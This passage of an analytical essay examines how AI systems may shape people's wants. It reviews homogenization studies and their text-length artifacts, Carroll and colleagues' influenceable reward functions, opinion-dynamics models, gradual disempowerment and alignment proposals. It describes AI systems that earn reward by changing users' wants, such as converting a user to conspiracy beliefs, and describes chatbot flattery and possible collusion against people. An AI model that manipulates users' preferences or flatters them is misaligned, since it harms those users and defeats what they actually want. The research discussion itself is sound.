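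A narrower choice of research topics would come closer to a change in framing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites work by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI increased individual scientists' output and citations three- to fivefold while scientists as a whole studied a smaller range of topics. If so, each scientist has a good reason to use AI even if science as a whole loses. But scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been more productive or may work in fields with plenty of data.

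A study of political discussion shows how researchers can mistake an effect of text length for AI's influence. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on the discussion site Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT came out, while progressives had not. Liu used a language model to turn each of six million comments into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Liu withdrew the finding in November, in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

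The measure varied with the length of the comments. Conservatives' comments in one of the two forums shrank from about 109 words in 2019 to about 61 in 2022, then stayed at roughly that length. As the comments got shorter, they seemed to grow more varied, and when they stopped getting shorter, something seemed to have interrupted that trend. Cutting 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 changed their similarity eight times as much as the supposed effect of ChatGPT. When Liu compared only comments of similar length, the effect disappeared. Liu also tried more than two thousand other dates, and the release of ChatGPT did not stand out among them. Conservative and progressive comments had become more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

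The problem also occurs outside Reddit. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that answers on two technical Stack Exchange sites also seemed to converge after ChatGPT's release. They then replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length. This removed any real change in what people were saying, but the apparent convergence remained. News also complicates the measurement. After a big political event, comments become more similar for several weeks because everyone is discussing the same thing, whether or not they agree about it.

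Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure similarity in this way. Twelve follow texts over time, and Liu and Shu judged six of those to be at medium or high risk of the same error. They could not confirm that similarity scores had been adjusted for length in any of the twelve. Burtch's study is one of the twelve, so his finding about contestants' approaches needs the same check. Randomised experiments are less prone to this error. In one, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that stories by writers who saw a story idea from an AI system were more alike than stories by writers who didn't. Liu and Shu found the same result when they measured the similarity again with three different language models.

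If everyone in a forum changed the subject together, even an accurate measure of similarity could miss the change, because it compares people's comments only with one another.

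## Aligning AI with wants that AI helps to form

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and most methods treat those wants as given. But a system that also helps to form people's wants can succeed either by satisfying the wants they already have or by changing their wants to match what it provides. A company that measured only customer satisfaction could not tell which had happened.

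### Whose wants count when wants change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the first request.

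Engineers usually describe what a person wants with a reward function, which scores each action the system might take in each situation. The best policy, or way of choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she rates things. The system's actions can change this state as well as the world. The same event can therefore score high under her current reward function and low under one she might come to have. If no policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, someone has to decide which of them counts.

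An AI system aligned with current wants counts each moment as the person rates it at the time. This seems the natural choice, and recommender systems that maximise clicks roughly follow it, but it can reward a system for changing what people want. Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. He rates seeing them at −100 before he believes them and at +100 each time afterwards. His ratings add up to zero after two steps and to 100 after three, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead does best by converting him.

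A system that served Bob's initial wants would leave him alone if he didn't start out as a believer. If he did, it would keep him one, and win him back if he lost his belief. Such a system can also push people away from the wants it serves. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. The system motivates him to become one, then goes on encouraging him even though he hates the life, because he wanted to be a poet at the start.

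Judging a system by people's final wants has an advantage, because people often understand their choices better in retrospect. But if only their final judgment counts, the system may do anything to make it favorable. Carroll and colleagues think that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies comes close to this standard, which would help explain why chatbots flatter.

They also consider five less obvious standards, each of which has a cost.

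| Standard | Cost |
|---|---|
| The wants the person would have had at each point without the system | The system can't help her to improve on them, and may still push someone like Derek into poetry |
| Current wants, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Current wants, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
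| One set of wants that somebody has picked as the right one | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set of wants the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system's policy below doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies |

The last standard is the most cautious and would protect Bob, but it would also rule out a good deal of teaching. The numbers in Bob's case could equally fit a boy who hates piano lessons but would come to love them, and many people would then want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues accept that the mathematics alone can't distinguish such cases. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another through changes of mind in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

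Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing someone's wants if those wants develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They admit that this baseline is hard to specify in practice, and it becomes harder when a whole community uses AI. Without her chatbot, the warehouse worker would still get some of her wants from co-workers who use theirs. Every company could then truthfully say that its system had hardly changed any one user, even though all the systems together had changed everybody. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to the changing wants of a group, but leave that for later work.

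### How far a steady pull can go

Over many years, a system's effect on someone depends on whether anything holds her wants in place. Models of opinion dynamics represent an opinion as a number that changes according to a rule. In the simplest well-known rule, from John French and Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly takes a weighted average of her own opinion and other people's. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended this rule in 1990 to account for people's own beliefs and prejudices. In their version, as *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains, each person also has an "innate" opinion, which stays fixed and private while the opinion she expresses changes.

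An invented example shows how much this addition matters. Its percentages are not estimates of any actual system's influence. Suppose the warehouse worker's view of the strike starts at 0, and a chatbot that never changes its position stands at 1. In DeGroot's rule, each round of conversation moves her 5 per cent of the remaining distance:

new view = 0.95 × old view + 0.05 × 1

After n rounds, 0.95ⁿ of the gap is left. This falls to about half in 14 rounds and goes on falling towards zero. In Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, suppose that her original view keeps a weight of 10 per cent and that the remaining 90 per cent works as before:

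new view = 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × (0.95 × old view + 0.05 × 1)

She stops moving when her new view equals her old one, which happens at 0.045 ÷ 0.145, or about 0.31.

| Rounds | Distance moved, no anchor | Distance moved, 10% weight on original view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 14 | 51% | 28% |
| 45 | 90% | 31% |
| No limit | 100% | 31% |

A weaker pull from the chatbot only delays the result unless her original view anchors her. Where she settles then depends on how strong the anchor is compared with the pull. If her original view had a weight of only 1 per cent, she would settle 83 per cent of the way to the chatbot's position.

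A person's anchor can also change from one discussion to the next. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version in which people hold a series of discussions and start each one with the opinion they had at the end of the last. If the worker has one long conversation a week, her 10 per cent then goes to whatever she thought at the start of that week's conversation. The first conversation moves her 31 per cent of the way to the chatbot's opinion, and each later one moves her 31 per cent of the remaining distance. She has moved 52 per cent of the way after two conversations and 84 per cent after five. She could be equally stubborn every week and still end up agreeing with the chatbot almost completely.

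The rules also differ in what happens if she stops using the chatbot. Without an anchor she keeps her current view, while a fixed anchor draws her back to her original one. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect of a single conversation later faded, which fits an anchor better, but people's friends could also have persuaded them to change back. *Countering Election Sway* reports Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's claim that the anchored rule is the only one tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. Friedkin helped to invent the rule, so he is not a neutral judge. The tests also concern opinions, which can change without changing what someone wants.

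The content claim, that other people help to supply what wants are about, affects what the anchor could be. An atomist would say the anchor is a want the worker has on her own account. A defender of the unlimited content claim would deny that she has any such want, because they hold that every want gets its content from a language or practice she shares with others. Other people can still provide an anchor. Suppose she has none of her own, and gives 10 per cent weight to a friend who never changes his mind and 5 per cent to the chatbot. She settles a third of the way from the friend's position to the chatbot's, nearly the same as before. But if the friend does listen to her, and neither of them has an anchor, both end up with the chatbot's view, even if he has never used it.

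So it matters a great deal whether the content claim holds for every want or only for some. The want for water seems to need no shared practice, and no change in how people talk will remove it. If the idea of a fair wage does depend on a shared practice, other people keep it stable, together with things like laws, contracts and old books. An AI system that took part in enough of the conversations about these could change that idea too. But a person can still hold firmly to ideas that came from other people, as the worker can with the ideas about unions that her father shaped years ago.

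A system can also affect a group's opinions without stating one of its own. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who use AI to express their views, so that others hear an altered version. In one extension of the model, people hold less firmly to their innate opinion as the opinions they hear move further from it. If the worker's hold on their own opinion weakened in this way, it would be weakest when they most needed it.

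None of these models represents framing. In each, an opinion is a position on a fixed scale, such as from opposing the strike to supporting it, so the models cannot represent a worker who has stopped asking whether her pay is fair.

### Culture that no longer depends on people

Jan Kulveit, who called for a theory of hierarchical agency, argued with colleagues in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that people could slowly lose influence over society even if no AI system seizes power. His short version, in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, is that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they cannot run without them. When human thinking is no longer useful to these systems, he expects them to serve people less well.

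Until now, customs have depended on people to spread them and do the work that sustains them. A sect that forbade its members to farm or earn money would soon have died out. If machines did the farming and AI systems wrote most of the sermons, such a sect could last indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-generated material to change how culture evolves, and warn that some of it may exploit human weaknesses. They also think that human losses of influence in culture, politics and the economy would reinforce one another.

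The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that this old check on culture would disappear, but argues that another would remain. Even if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, people who still own most of the wealth will decide what to pay for. People exploited by AI will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish instead.

This reply assumes that demand is independent of supply. If people learn what to enjoy from what AI systems offer them, their purchases will reward the systems that shaped their tastes. People also need an idea of flourishing before they can copy those who flourish, and much of that idea comes from their culture. The reply works best for harms that are hard to describe as anything but harms, such as illness and early death. It works less well when workers stop asking about fair pay and start asking about budgeting,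 since a worker who budgets carefully may seem to be doing well.

The post doesn't claim to refute the argument, and it sketches a version that its author found more convincing than expected. In that version, people who profit from letting AI systems pursue worthless projects adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They avoid systems that would tell them the truth, and explain away studies that show the systems they prefer are less reliable. The post also suggests that the decline would be slow enough for people to deal with such problems as they emerge, but that depends on whether people still recognise them as problems.

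Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control. It expects checks and balances to last because defeating them would require AI systems to collude against people, and Chinese and American systems are unlikely to do so. The point about control is fair, since nobody ever steered culture as a whole. The point about collusion is weaker, because the argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require the systems to cooperate. In the naming games, copies of one model settled on the same letter without a plan, and two companies' models both tended to describe tangrams by their geometry. These results don't show whether different companies' models also lean the same way about wages or religion, and rivalry between the companies might well keep their models' leanings different.

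In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that strengthens a trend. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies and changed how they developed. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before any such system exists.

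There is some evidence of small-scale resistance, such as the apparent retreat from "delve". Workers who noticed that their chatbots always steered them towards budgeting could make that a grievance too. Jedlička uses his historical cases mainly to suggest what could happen, so they show that a slow decline is not inevitable, but not that it is unlikely. Opposition also has to start with people who want something different, and the argument he criticises is about whether such people would remain.

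### Proposals for protecting how wants form

One proposal is to have many AI systems that serve different people. In *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, Reisman and Whitt (2024) would ask of any AI assistant, "whom does it serve?" They doubt that a developer can align one system with everybody's interests. They would rather have users choose their own agents, which would owe them duties of care and loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client. One agent might decide what appears in a person's news feed, while another negotiates prices with a shop's system. Reisman and Whitt admit that companies may resist building agents loyal to somebody else.

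This would help a population keep disagreeing, but it would do less to protect any one person's wants. Suppose half the workers use a system that stands at 1, the other half use one that stands at −1, and the two halves never talk. Under DeGroot's rule the halves end up far apart, but each worker's final position depends only on which system she uses, not on what she thought before. Making Alice's agent loyal to her doesn't settle the matter either, because the agent would still have to decide which version of Alice to serve as her wants change.

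Other researchers want to change what AI systems aim at. In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects, instead of anyone's preferences. Joe Edelman and colleagues (2025) want "thick" models of value that distinguish lasting values from passing preferences. Such standards would help with Alice. A good dietitian doesn't drop her advice because the patient has stopped worrying, but she doesn't force the patient to follow it either. Her profession's norms limit what she may do to win the patient's approval, and they don't change during the consultation. But somebody still has to choose the norms, and Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with picking one set of wants as the right one. The people who negotiate the norms may also have learned from AI systems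 how to describe what they value.

Public deliberation is a way to let everyone take part in that choice. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, an early proposal, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) suggested aligning powerful AI with the "will of humanity". They borrowed Thomas Hobbes's idea that a person's will is her last desire before she acts. They define the will of humanity as everyone's considered judgements about all possible futures, in so far as these determine what people would voluntarily do. They imagine recording it in a huge table with a row for each person, but leave open how to turn the rows into a single decision. They also say that a system which affects only some people should usually follow only those people's will.

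Their definition refers to each person's will at a particular time, so it again raises the choice between initial, current and final wants. They also hope that AI will improve deliberation, for example by tailoring it to each participant, and that better deliberation will in turn guide AI. This could work well, but it also creates the circularity that the proposal needs to avoid. A system that became better at drawing out what people want might also become better at leading them to want something easy to provide. Groups using the Habermas Machine often preferred its wording to their own, which makes this concern plausible. Organisers could at least check for it by having some randomly chosen groups deliberate without AI and comparing the questions that each kind of group raises.

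Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, instead trained a language model to promote "collective agency", which they define as a continual growth in knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Two copies of the model discussed invented dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator. Each copy played a character with fixed aims that conflicted with the other's, such as cutting costs and getting the best quality. A second model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan and, if so, scored it from 0 to 5 for collective agency. If they hadn't agreed after seven turns, the score was 0. Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that the trained model did about as well on collective agency as one they had trained without negotiation, and was much better at resolving conflicts.

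No people took part in these negotiations, so the result doesn't show that anybody's agency grew. Since the characters' aims never changed, the training also avoided the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe. The scoring rule is a more serious concern, because a failure to agree can never score better than the worst compromise. That may be reasonable when deciding who gets a ventilator, since somebody has to get it, but some disagreements ought to continue. If a company offers its workers a budgeting course when they want higher pay, a mediator with this training might find wording that both sides could accept, and then there would be no strike vote. Reisman and Whitt's separate, loyal agents would be more likely to keep the disagreement going, though decisions would be slower.

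### Every culture forms wants

People got most of their wants from others long before chatbots existed. One worker may have learned from her father to admire strikes, and another may have learned from hers to despise them, though neither was asked for permission as a child. If people normally form wants this way, it is hard to see why the process should be worse when a chatbot takes part.

Scale is part of the answer, since a father has a few children and a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. But churches, broadcasters and school systems have also reached millions. Unlike them, a chatbot can answer each person's objections every day, which makes its influence more like a father's than theirs.

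Uniformity seems a better reason for concern. Families and villages teach different things, so someone can usually see what is wrong with what others have learned to accept. The women in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water because the people who ran the programme had not grown used to bad water. If everyone took advice from the same few models, there might be fewer such outsiders. So far, though, the convergence is clearer in people's style than in their ideas.

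Ownership matters because a company can retrain its chatbot and within a day change what it tells every user about low pay, whereas nobody owns a language or can change what its words mean overnight. The company also has an interest in what those users want, particularly if it sells subscriptions or advertising. Newspapers and television stations have owners with interests too, and governments have limited how many of them one person can own. Governments set those limits without first working out which of the audience's wants were authentic.

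These replies are reasons to limit a certain kind of power, whoever has it. They would apply equally to a state church that taught everyone the same catechism and could rewrite it at will, so they don't show that a want is less a person's own because a machine helped to form it.

Answerability is another reason. The worker can ask her father whether his stories were true, and he has to live with her if she finds out that they weren't. A chatbot's account of its own reply is unreliable. The company could give a better one, but a worker won't think to ask if she hasn't noticed that her writing assistant is slanted. Much of culture is no more answerable. Nobody can change a proverb or explain why it says what it does. But a company can change its chatbot's answers about fair wages, so users can reasonably expect it to explain the current ones.
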